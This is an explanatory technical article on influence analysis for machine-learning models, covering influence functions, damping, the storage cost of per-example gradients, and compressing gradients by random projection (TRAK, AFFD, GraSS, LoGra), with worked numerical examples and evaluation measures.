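# Logging Compressed Gradients During Training for Later Influence Analysis

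## What does influence analysis estimate, and why not save every gradient?

Influence analysis, also known as training data attribution, estimates how individual training examples changed a machine-learning model's behaviour. Developers use it to find mislabelled examples, choose data for further training, and trace an unwanted output to the training texts that contributed to it. Most methods that work on large models need a gradient for every training example. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's adjustable values (parameters), that shows in which direction and how strongly the example pushes each parameter. In a model with billions of parameters, a single gradient takes up gigabytes. Logging compressed gradients means saving a much smaller record of each one, during training or afterwards, so that researchers can later estimate influence for questions nobody had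 thought of when the model was trained.

### Removing an example and retraining

Influence analysis estimates how a model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train again and compare the two models, which statisticians call leave-one-out retraining. This takes a full training run per example, or a million runs for a data set of a million examples. It is also noisy, because two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models if their random starting points or batch orders differ, and removing one example among millions may change the model less than that.

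*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example, without retraining.

The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts example $z$, and training lowers the average loss $R(\theta)$ over all $n$ examples. The per-example gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as each parameter rises; a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step. The query is the output or behaviour whose causes in training someone wants to find. The calculation represents the query by the gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ of a numerical measure $f(\theta)$, such as the loss on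 a test example or the log-probability of a particular answer.

### The influence function

Suppose training has reached the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum shifts by some small amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0.$$

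Since $\Delta$ is small, the first term is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move (the curvature). In the second term the shift makes only a negligible difference. That leaves $H\Delta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

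To turn a change in parameters into a change in the query, multiply by the query gradient. The influence of $z$ on $f$, per unit of extra weight, is

$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing it means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal I(z)/n$. If $f$ is a loss and this predicted change is positive, removal would make the model worse on the query, so the example had been helping. Papers differ on whether they keep the minus sign in the definition.

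A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Let the training data be 100 numbers whose average is 3, and let the loss on each number be $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The best parameter is the average, $\theta=3$, and the second derivative is 1, so $H=1$. One of the numbers is 6, with gradient $3-6=-3$. The query is the loss on an unseen number, 5, which is $\tfrac12(3-5)^2=2$ and has gradient $-2$. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will raise the query loss by $(-2)(-3)/100=0.06$. The other 99 numbers average about 2.970, so the actual rise is 0.061. If the training set is only 1, 2 and 6, the average is still 3, but the predicted rise is 2 and the actual rise is 4.125. The prediction is less accurate here because the formula assumes a small change, and removing the 6 drops a third of the data.

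The curvature equals 1 in this example, so it has no effect, but in larger models it can determine the ranking. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as a measure of how much the other training examples resist a change in the parameters. An example can move the parameters a long way if it pulls them in a direction that barely affects the loss on the rest of the data. When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the influence calculation for a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, although many were harmful.

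### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training reaches it. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks, because many different settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. The loss can then be flat in some directions, which leaves the Hessian without an inverse, or curve downwards in others, where the inverse pushes the estimate in the wrong direction.

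Two repairs are standard. Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H+\lambda I$. The second repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, the average over the data of $J^{\top}H_yJ$, where $J$ describes how the network's outputs respond to its parameters and $H_y$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the network as linear around its current parameters. In exchange, $G$ never curves downwards so long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual language-model loss is, and $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse. The working formula becomes

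$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

with $\theta$ now simply the parameters at the end of training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, using a layer-by-layer approximation of $G$ called EK-FAC.

The choice of $\lambda$ affects the influence scores. The table shows this for two parameters with curvatures 4 and 0.25, a query gradient of (1, 1), and two training examples: A with gradient (2, 0) and B with gradient (0, 1). It lists the size of each example's score, omitting the common minus sign.

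| Curvature correction | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain inner product) | 2 | 1 |
| Inverse curvature, no damping | 0.5 | 4 |
| Damping of 0.25 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Damping of 10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Curvature puts B ahead, since B pulls in the flat direction. Heavy damping swamps the curvature and puts A back in front.

Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts, and finds that three of them account for most of it. First, retraining starts from scratch, while the influence function starts from the finished model. Second, damping holds the parameters close to where they were. Third, if the model had not converged, retraining changes it in ways unrelated to the missing example. The other two parts, error from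 the linear approximation and error from solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. The formula is a good estimate of a more local counterfactual, which the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function. This counterfactual starts from the finished model, removes the example's weight, and adjusts the parameters while penalising any departure from the model's current parameters and predictions.

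This may explain an early success by Koh and Liang, who found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small image network that had not converged. They had continued training from the existing parameters instead of restarting from random ones. For language models, Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as a wholesale reorganisation of the network's internal representations. The formula also does not account for when in training an example appeared.

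Two attribution methods can disagree without either being inaccurate, because they may estimate different kinds of influence. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about influence must specify the behaviour, the change to the example, and the training process that follows the change. The paper tests this on a simple clothing-image classifier for which the effects could be computed accurately. Changing only the training process, from a single gradient step to re-optimisation after a tiny change in weight, gave rankings with almost no correlation. A plain inner product of gradients approximates the effect of the single step, while adding the inverse curvature approximates re-optimisation. The same stored gradients can be used for both estimates, but the results may differ greatly.

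### The size of a gradient

Only $\nabla f$ in the influence formula depends on the query. The training gradients are the same for every query about a given checkpoint, so it would make sense to compute them once and save them.

Gradients take up too much storage to save every one. A gradient has one number per parameter, and each number takes two bytes in half precision. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts the gradient for one training example at 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, 62.4 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model, and 162 MB for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) has 365 million short passages and documents. At 16 GB each, their gradients would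 take up 5.8 billion GB.

Grosse and colleagues point out that reading full gradients back from disk is slower than computing them again, so adding more disks would not solve the problem. But recomputing the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining did, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars, and a naive implementation repeats that computation for every query.

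It may seem odd that this is a problem at all, given that training has already worked through every example. The reason is that training never needs the individual gradients. In its simplest form, a training step on a batch of $B$ examples is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L(z_{ki},\theta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size and $z_{ki}$ is the $i$-th example in batch $k$. Only the sum enters the update. Training software adds the contributions together as it computes them, usually without ever forming a separate gradient for each example, and discards the sum after the step. Nobody can undo the addition later: gradients of (3, −1) and (−1, 2) give the sum (2, 1), and so do countless other pairs. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a batch of 1,000 examples, the sum takes 16 GB in half precision and the separate gradients would take 16 TB, at every step.

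### Training-time logs and after-training passes

Gradient information can be collected during or after training. A training-time log records it as the model trains on each batch, using the parameters at that step. An after-training pass goes through the training data again and computes the gradients at a fixed, saved checkpoint.

Many papers use "logging" or "storing" gradients to mean computing them in a pass after training. Heo and colleagues, for example, take every gradient at the finished model, as do Chang and colleagues when they build their index of gradients. These gradients can differ a great deal from those recorded during training. Suppose the earlier one-parameter model starts at $\theta=0$ and one training example equals 3. At the first step, the example's gradient is −3, and it pulls the parameter upwards. At the end of training, when $\theta=3$, its gradient is zero, so an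 after-training pass would assign it no influence on anything, even though it helped bring the parameter to its final value.

An after-training pass needs another forward and backward computation for every example, but anyone with the checkpoint and the data can run it at any time and rerun it with better settings. A training-time log reuses the backward computation that training already performs, but someone has to decide on it before the run begins, and it can slow training. Accuracy figures from an after-training pass may not hold for a training-time log.

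### Four ways around the storage problem

| Option | What to keep | Work for a new query |
|---|---|---|
| Store sketches | A short vector for each training example | Compress one query gradient and compare it with the stored vectors |
| Recompute from checkpoints | Several checkpoints and the training data | Compute the training gradients again at each checkpoint |
| Store curvature, recompute gradients | One checkpoint, its approximate curvature and the training data | Compute the training gradients again, once for a whole group of queries |
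| Compute scores during training | One number per example and query | Not possible for a query chosen after training |

A gradient sketch is a short vector, computed from a gradient, that approximately preserves its inner products with other gradients. Chang and colleagues used sketches so that they could process each pretraining example once and reuse the result for all later searches. Each sketch has 65,536 numbers instead of roughly 8 billion. The drawback is an approximation that they had to choose before seeing the queries.

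Tracing an example's effect exactly through every later training step would require the parameters from each of those steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead approximates the effect from a few saved checkpoints. Its method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats gradients and curvature as statistically steady within each one. The paper's experiments used six checkpoints.

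Grosse and colleagues store the curvature, which they need to fit only once per model, and recompute the training gradients. To share each pass over the training data among many queries, they compress the query gradients rather than the training gradients, hold hundreds of them in memory, and compare each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. The compression loses very little, but later queries need a new pass over the data.

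Computing scores during training avoids storing gradients. At each step, the software compares the gradients in the batch with the gradients of queries chosen in advance and saves only the resulting scores. This suits a developer who already knows which behaviours to watch, but it doesn't help with unexpected behaviour discovered after release, which is where sketches are most useful.

### How researchers test the scores

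Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. The most common is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced to check attribution scores against retraining. The test draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, for instance half. For each subset it adds up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples inside, which gives a prediction, and it retrains the model on that subset to get the actual value of the query measure. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

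$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

averaged over many queries. A value of 1 means that the scores put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means no relation. Adding up scores assumes that examples act independently, so two near-duplicates that could each stand in for the other will mislead it. And since the LDS looks only at order, multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged; as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes, rank correlation does not measure whether predicted changes have the right magnitude.

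Retraining noise also lowers the LDS, so researchers usually retrain several times on each subset with different random seeds and average the results. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows how much noise remains. If $v$ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, then the noise left after averaging over $R$ seeds divides an ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $\sqrt{1+v/R}$. Under the paper's assumptions, the rank correlation shrinks as well. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, the paper estimates a median $v$ of 3.43. With that value, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one, so LDS figures from papers that used different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable.

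Counterfactual retraining tests only the examples that a method ranks as most influential. Researchers remove those examples, retrain the model, and measure how much worse it performs. A larger decline means a better selection. In their 2024 paper, Bae and colleagues check whether the retrained model misclassifies test images that the original classified correctly. Heo and colleagues, working with a language model, track the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts held-out text.

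Both tests take too much compute to run on a large model's full pretraining, so Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch score instead. They load the final checkpoint, keep the pretraining settings, take one extra training step on a single retrieved example, and record how much the probability of the query's target text changes. They average this change over the top ten examples for each query, and then over all queries. The score measures the effect of adding an example once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines the score differently. It trains on all the top examples together in one batch and reports the change in log-probability, so its scores are on a different scale from those of Chang and colleagues.

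## How does random projection compress a gradient?

Random projection multiplies a gradient with billions of entries by a matrix of random numbers to produce a sketch with a few thousand entries. If $g$ is a gradient with $p$ entries and $P$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $p$ columns, the sketch is $Pg$, which has $k$ entries. The software draws $P$ once, independently of the data, and uses it for every training example and every query. The gradient can't be reconstructed from its sketch, but the inner product of two sketches stays close to the inner product of the two gradients. The simplest influence scores are calculated from these inner products alone.

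### Why inner products survive

The gradients $g=(2,1)$ and $h=(1,3)$ have inner product $2+3=5$. A projection matrix with a single row of random signs reduces each gradient to one number. The row $(+1,+1)$ gives 3 and 4, whose product is 12, and the row $(+1,-1)$ gives 1 and −2, whose product is −2. The other two possible rows reverse both signs and give the same products. Neither product is close to 5, but their average is 5. This is because each product equals the inner product plus cross terms such as $g_1h_2$, whose random signs cancel on average.

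One row is far too noisy, so a sketch uses $k$ rows and averages over them. Dividing every entry of $P$ by $\sqrt k$ builds the averaging into the matrix. If the entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(Pg)^\top(Ph)\big]=g^\top h,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[(Pg)^\top(Ph)\big]=\frac{\|g\|^2\|h\|^2+(g^\top h)^2}{k}.$$

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, extends this to a collection of vectors. For $n$ vectors and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a random projection to $k$ numbers preserves every pairwise distance to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, with high probability, if $k$ is on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. The required $k$ does not depend on the length of the original vectors, so a larger model does not need longer sketches for this purpose. Going from a million examples to a billion raises the required $k$ by half, while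 halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

A guarantee about distances extends to inner products through the identity $g^\top h=\tfrac14(\|g+h\|^2-\|g-h\|^2)$, which *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) applies to vectors of length one. If the projection preserves the squared lengths of the sum and the difference to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, the inner product of two such vectors changes by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound is the same however small the inner product is, so the relative error can be largest for weak similarities.

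### Noise in a large search

Suppose each sketch has 4,096 numbers and the gradients have length one. For two unrelated gradients, whose true inner product is zero, the inner product of their sketches has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$, or about 0.016. That error is tolerable for a single comparison, but a search over a million examples selects the highest scores. The largest of a million normal draws is on average about 4.9 standard errors above zero, so the highest-scoring unrelated example scores about 0.076 by chance.

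A training example with a true similarity of 0.05 would be hard to pick out. That score is 3.2 standard errors above zero, but roughly 700 of the million unrelated examples would score higher by chance. Sketches of 65,536 numbers, the length that Chang and colleagues used, would make the example stand out by cutting the standard error to 1/256 and the largest chance score to about 0.019, but they take 16 times the storage. An alternative that needs less storage is to keep the short sketches and recompute the full gradients for the 50,000 highest-scoring examples. This shortlist would contain the example about 94% of the time, but recomputing the gradients requires a checkpoint from the right point in training.

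### TRAK

Park and colleagues built their attribution method, TRAK, around random projection. TRAK treats the trained network as if its output were a linear function of its parameters near their final values. The gradient of the output on each example then plays the part of the input features in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a well-tested formula for leaving out one example. That regression would have one feature per network parameter, so TRAK first projects each gradient to $k$ numbers. If $\phi_i$ is the sketch for training example $i$, $\phi(z)$ the sketch for the query, and $\Phi$ the matrix with the training sketches as its rows, the score is

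$$\tau_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stands in for the curvature. It has only $k$ rows and columns, so inverting it is easy. TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a different random part of the data, and on some tasks sets small scores to zero.

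TRAK computes each model's gradients in a pass after training. On CIFAR-10, it reached an LDS of 0.271 with 20 models and 20 minutes on one GPU, including the time to train the models. Datamodels, a method that fits its scores directly to retraining results, reached 0.199 with 5,000 models and 2,500 minutes. On a question-answering task with BERT, an early language model, TRAK scored 0.416 in 640 minutes and datamodels scored 0.344 in 176,000 minutes. Datamodels can outscore TRAK, but only with even more computation.

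As the sketch length $k$ grew, the inner products kept getting more accurate, but the LDS rose at first and then fell. Park and colleagues suspect that a short sketch regularises, much as damping does.

### The cost of the projection

The projection matrix is $k$ times as large as the gradient it compresses. Park and colleagues calculate that a matrix for 300 million parameters and 1,024 output numbers would take more than 1 TB. A matrix for 8 billion parameters and 4,096 output numbers would take 66 TB in half precision. Applying this larger matrix to one gradient would need about as much arithmetic as a forward and backward pass over 1,400 tokens, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

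TRAK's software avoids storing the random matrix by generating its entries on the GPU when needed and then discarding them. *Select or Project?* (2026) instead projects the gradient for each weight matrix separately, using a smaller random matrix for each, and joins the results.

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, replaces the dense matrix with a sequence of cheap operations. The method AFFD works as follows:

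1. Flip the sign of each gradient entry at random.
2. Mix the entries with a Hadamard transform, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions that spreads each entry over the whole vector.
3. Multiply each entry by its own random number.
4. Mix again, keep the first $k$ entries and rescale them.

The mixing matters because a few entries may account for most of a gradient's length, and a random selection of $k$ entries would probably miss them. Memory use grows in proportion to $p$ and running time in proportion to $p\log p$, whatever the length of the sketch. A second method, QK, multiplies the gradient by a large random matrix built from several small ones. The table lists the time in milliseconds to sketch one gradient on a V100 GPU.

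| Numbers in the sketch | TRAK's projection | AFFD | QK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 359 | 213 | 84 |
| 32,768 | 2,047 | 215 | 82 |
| 262,144 | 15,500 | 209 | 90 |

QK is faster than AFFD but needs longer sketches. To reach a correlation of 0.95 with the exact inner products for GPT-2, AFFD needed 1,024 numbers and QK needed 16,384. For 0.99, AFFD needed 8,192 and QK needed 131,072. Older methods use random shuffling, which is very slow on Google's TPU chips, so Schioppa redesigned that step. The redesign cut the time on TPUs from 8,694 milliseconds, for the older method from which AFFD derives, to 134 milliseconds.

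Using the gradient of only one layer, a common shortcut, did worse. The best single layer of GPT-2 reached a correlation of 0.90 with the full inner products and the token embeddings only 0.16, while a simplified version of AFFD reached 0.98 with 8,192 numbers. Schioppa did not test the scores against retraining. It is also easier to get a high correlation over pairs of examples than to find one weak match among a million.

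*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) saves more time by not reading most of the gradient. It first keeps the same random subset of entries for every example. It then applies a sparse projection, which adds each kept entry, with a random sign, to just one of the $k$ output numbers. The running time depends on how many entries the first step keeps, not on $k$. A variant chooses the subset by optimisation instead of at random, with similar results.

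The table compares methods that compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers for use in TRAK, on an image classifier with 4.8 million parameters and a music model with 13.3 million. The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform is an older method that also mixes the entries before sampling them. All the gradients come from passes run after training.

| Method | Image LDS | Image seconds | Music LDS | Music seconds |
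|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform | 0.475 | 81.9 | 0.401 | 269.9 |
| Sparse projection of the whole gradient | 0.475 | 17.5 | 0.386 | 21.3 |
| GraSS | 0.455 | 0.4 | 0.341 | 2.7 |
| Random subset only | 0.424 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.5 |

GraSS is 100 to 200 times faster than the transform, but its LDS is 0.02 lower for the image classifier and 0.06 lower for the music model. Keeping only a random subset of the gradient's entries works surprisingly well on the classifier but badly on the music model. Hu and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for its success.

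Beyond a certain point, faster compression saves little time overall. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of GraSS for linear layers compressed 73,811 tokens per second, against 26,863 for LoGra, which projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. The whole after-training pass sped up by only 18%, because computing the gradients took most of the time.

### Why influence needs more than inner products

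The influence formula has an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. The usual shortcut compresses the curvature matrix $F$ along with the gradients and inverts the small version:

$$\tilde\tau_\lambda(g,h)=(Pg)^\top\big(PFP^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}(Ph).$$

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma applies to $Pg$ and $Ph$ but not to the inverse. In the earlier example with curvatures 4 and 0.25 and a query gradient of (1, 1), the exact undamped scores, ignoring the minus sign, were 0.5 for A, with gradient (2, 0), and 4 for B, with gradient (0, 1). A projection with a single row of random signs compresses each gradient, and the curvature, to one number. If the two signs match, the query becomes 2, A becomes 2 and B becomes 1 (or all three with a minus sign), and the curvature becomes $4+0.25=4.25$. The scores are then $4/4.25=0.94$ for A and $2/4.25=0.47$ for B, which reverses their order.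 If the signs differ, the query becomes zero and so do both scores.

Averaged over the signs, the plain inner products are 2 for A and 1 for B, which is correct. The influence scores average 0.47 for A and 0.24 for B, but B's score should be eight times A's. The projection has merged the flat direction with the steep one, so the inverse can no longer amplify the flat direction separately.

### How long the sketch must be

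In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) work out when the shortcut is accurate. Their main results apply to gradients in the range of $F$, meaning gradients with no component in any direction of zero curvature. If $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the training gradients, a common choice called the empirical Fisher matrix, every training gradient meets this condition.

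Without damping, the shortcut preserves influence exactly if the projection keeps all the directions in the range of $F$ distinct. This requires $k$ to be at least the rank of $F$, which is the number of independent directions in that range. With a shorter sketch, the percentage error can be arbitrarily large for some gradients. In a large network the rank is usually close to the number of training examples, so with a million examples, each sketch would need about a million numbers.

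TRAK has no explicit damping, and for the question-answering task each of its sketches had 4,000 numbers, while the training set had 50,000 examples. If the rank was close to the number of examples, those sketches were too short to reproduce undamped influence. The resulting scores still had a better LDS than datamodels, so a score can predict retraining well without closely matching the influence formula.

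With damping $\lambda$, the rank gives way to the effective dimension, which counts each direction according to how its curvature $\lambda_i$ compares with the damping:

$$d_\lambda=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}.$$

A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ counts as nearly 1, and one far below it as nearly 0. For curvatures of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the rank is 5, but the effective dimension is 2.5 with damping of 1 and 4.4 with damping of 0.01. The sketch needs a length on the order of $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, plus a small term for the chance of failure. The error is then at most

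$$|\tilde\tau_\lambda(g,h)-\tau_\lambda(g,h)|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\tau_0(g,g)\,\tau_0(h,h)},$$

where $\tau_\lambda$ is the exact damped influence, again without its minus sign, and $\tau_0$ is the undamped version. As with plain inner products, the bound is weakest for pairs with little influence on each other. Hu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, random matrices with normal entries cannot manage with fewer numbers than this.

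More damping therefore permits shorter sketches, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. In experiments on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each, an intermediate level of damping usually gave the best LDS. Sketch lengths of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension were enough to come close to the best attainable LDS. The paper recommends first choosing the damping with long sketches and a validation set, then setting $k$ from the effective dimension. This order isn't possible when logging during training, because $k$ must be fixed before the model and its curvature exist. A pilot run on a smaller model could give a rough estimate of the effective dimension, though the theory does not cover how it changes with model size.

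The third case covers methods such as LoGra that use two smaller projections per layer. The theory assumes that the layer's curvature also splits into two smaller matrices (a Kronecker product), $A$ for the layer's inputs and $E$ for the gradients at its outputs. Without damping, the length of each projection must be at least the rank of its matrix. With damping, each needs a length on the order of its matrix's effective dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$, with the damping rescaled for each matrix. The size of the stored sketch is the product of the two lengths, so it grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times the storage, compared with four times for a single projection. In return, the software never has to form the full gradient.

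When a query is an unseen example, its gradient may lie partly outside the range of $F$. The exact formula gives that part no influence, but the projection can mix it with the rest of the gradient and produce a false score. The proven limit on this leakage requires the sketch length to grow with the full rank of $F$, even with damping. In the experiments, the leakage shrank quickly as the sketches grew, so much shorter sketches may be enough in practice.

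The theory does not extend to EK-FAC, and it compares sketched influence only with unsketched influence, not with retraining. Damping lets a sketch discard low-curvature directions with little change to the damped formula's result, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that those directions may be important for matching real leave-one-out effects.

### Keeping the random seed

Random projection suits training-time logs because the projection matrix does not depend on the data, so logging can start at the first training step. A projection fitted to the data needs a sample of gradients first. With random projection, a developer can choose a random seed before training, compress gradients throughout the run, and regenerate the same matrix years later to compress the gradient of a new query. The developer stores only the seed, which takes a few bytes, instead of a matrix that could take terabytes.

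Every gradient in a comparison must go through the same projection. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a software library for attribution in large language models. The library derives the random numbers for each layer from a base seed, which it keeps fixed across training steps, processors and separate passes over the data. If two gradients are projected with different seeds, the random signs no longer match, and the expected inner product is zero whatever the gradients are. Even two identical gradients of length one would score around zero, give or take 0.016 for sketches of 4,096 numbers.

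The seed alone may not be enough to rebuild the matrix, because a different random-number generator, or the same one filling the matrix in a different order, would produce a different matrix from the same seed. The log should therefore also record the software version, the type of projection, its scaling, and the order and shape of the model's parameters. Saving one full gradient with its sketch makes it possible to test the regenerated projection, which should reproduce the sketch from that gradient to within rounding error.

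## How is a sketch captured during the backward pass?

A training step adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch, but just before the addition, the values needed to compute each example's gradient are still separate in memory. In most layers of a language model, these values are two vectors per token (a word or part of a word). Software can project the vectors before multiplying them, which produces a sketch of each example's gradient without forming the full gradient.

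### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights $W$. For token $t$, the layer takes an input vector $a_t$ and outputs $Wa_t$. The backward pass, which computes gradients from the last layer to the first, later arrives at $g_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The weight in row $r$ and column $c$ multiplies entry $c$ of the input and adds the result to entry $r$ of the output, so token $t$ contributes $g_{t,r}\,a_{t,c}$ to that weight's gradient. Over the $T$ tokens of one example, the gradient of the whole matrix is

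$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of $g_t$ multiplied by every entry of $a_t$.

Training already stores $a_t$ from the forward pass and uses $g_t$ to backpropagate to the layer below. A single matrix multiplication then sums their outer products over every token of every example in the batch.

For instance, a training example might have two tokens. The first has input $(1,2)$ and output gradient $(3,-1)$, and the second has input $(0,1)$ and output gradient $(1,1)$. The two outer products add up to a gradient matrix with rows $(3,7)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

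### LoGra's two projections

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, built the method LoGra (low-rank gradient projection) on this structure. LoGra gives each layer two small projection matrices: $P_i$, with $k_i$ rows, for the inputs, and $P_o$, with $k_o$ rows, for the output gradients. Applying one to each side of the gradient matrix gives

$$P_o\Big(\sum_t g_t a_t^{\top}\Big)P_i^{\top}=\sum_t (P_o g_t)(P_i a_t)^{\top}.$$

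The right side can be computed from the projected vectors alone, without the full gradient that the left side requires. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) credits the two-sided projection to Pruthi and colleagues (2020).

In the two-token example, let $P_i$ be the single row $(1,1)$ and $P_o$ the single row $(1,-1)$. The first token's vectors project to 3 and 4, with product 12, and the second token's project to 1 and 0, with product 0. The sketch is the sum of these products, 12, and projecting the finished gradient matrix gives the same value. The multiplication has to come before the sum over tokens, because adding up the projected inputs and the projected output gradients first would give $4\times4=16$.

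The savings are large for a layer of realistic size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its gradient has one entry for each. With 64 rows in each projection matrix, the sketch has $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers. The table compares LoGra with a dense random projection that produces a sketch of the same length, for a 512-token example.

| | LoGra | Dense projection |
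|---|---|---|
| Entries in the projection matrices | 0.5 million | 69 billion |
| Their size in half precision | 1 MB | 137 GB |
| Multiplications per example | 0.27 billion | 77 billion |

LoGra projects inputs and output gradients separately, which makes some comparisons noisier. Suppose two one-token examples have input and output-gradient vectors of length one. If both their inputs and their output gradients are unrelated, the estimated inner product for each pair has a standard error of 1/8, and their product has a standard error of 1/64. A dense projection to 4,096 numbers has the same error. But if the inputs are identical and only the output gradients are unrelated, the input inner product is near 1 and the overall error is about 1/8, eight times larger. The true inner product is zero in both cases. Real gradients sum over many tokens and layers, which averages out some of this noise.

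### An add-on layer with a zero in the middle

Choe and colleagues implement LoGra by attaching a small branch to each linear layer. The branch consists of an encoder $P_i$, a square bottleneck matrix $B$ and a decoder $P_o^{\top}$, so the layer's output becomes

$$Wa_t+P_o^{\top}B\,P_i\,a_t.$$

Every entry of $B$ is zero, so the branch adds nothing to the output or to the gradient passed to the layer below. This leaves the model and its other gradients unchanged. The gradient of $B$ itself is not zero. The input to $B$ is $P_ia_t$ and the gradient at its output is $P_og_t$, so by the rule for linear layers the gradient of $B$ is $\sum_t(P_og_t)(P_ia_t)^{\top}$, which is the sketch. Standard tools for per-example gradients can compute it because $B$ has only 4,096 entries in the example above.

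The optimizer must not update any of the three matrices during training, because the branch would change the model as soon as $B$ became nonzero. Without the bottleneck, the branch would have the same design as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains two thin matrices alongside each frozen weight matrix.

The projection matrices can be random or fitted to data. Choe and colleagues tried fitting them by keeping only the directions in which a layer's inputs and output gradients are largest on average, since damping already suppresses directions of low curvature. The fitted matrices beat random ones on two image classifiers but did relatively poorly on GPT-2, and the paper's larger experiments use random matrices.

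### When to keep the two factors

Software can also save the vectors $a_t$ and $g_t$ themselves, without projecting them. These factors contain everything needed to rebuild the exact gradient. For a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, they take $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers per example, while the gradient takes $N_iN_o$. The factors are smaller if

$$T<\frac{N_iN_o}{N_i+N_o}.$$

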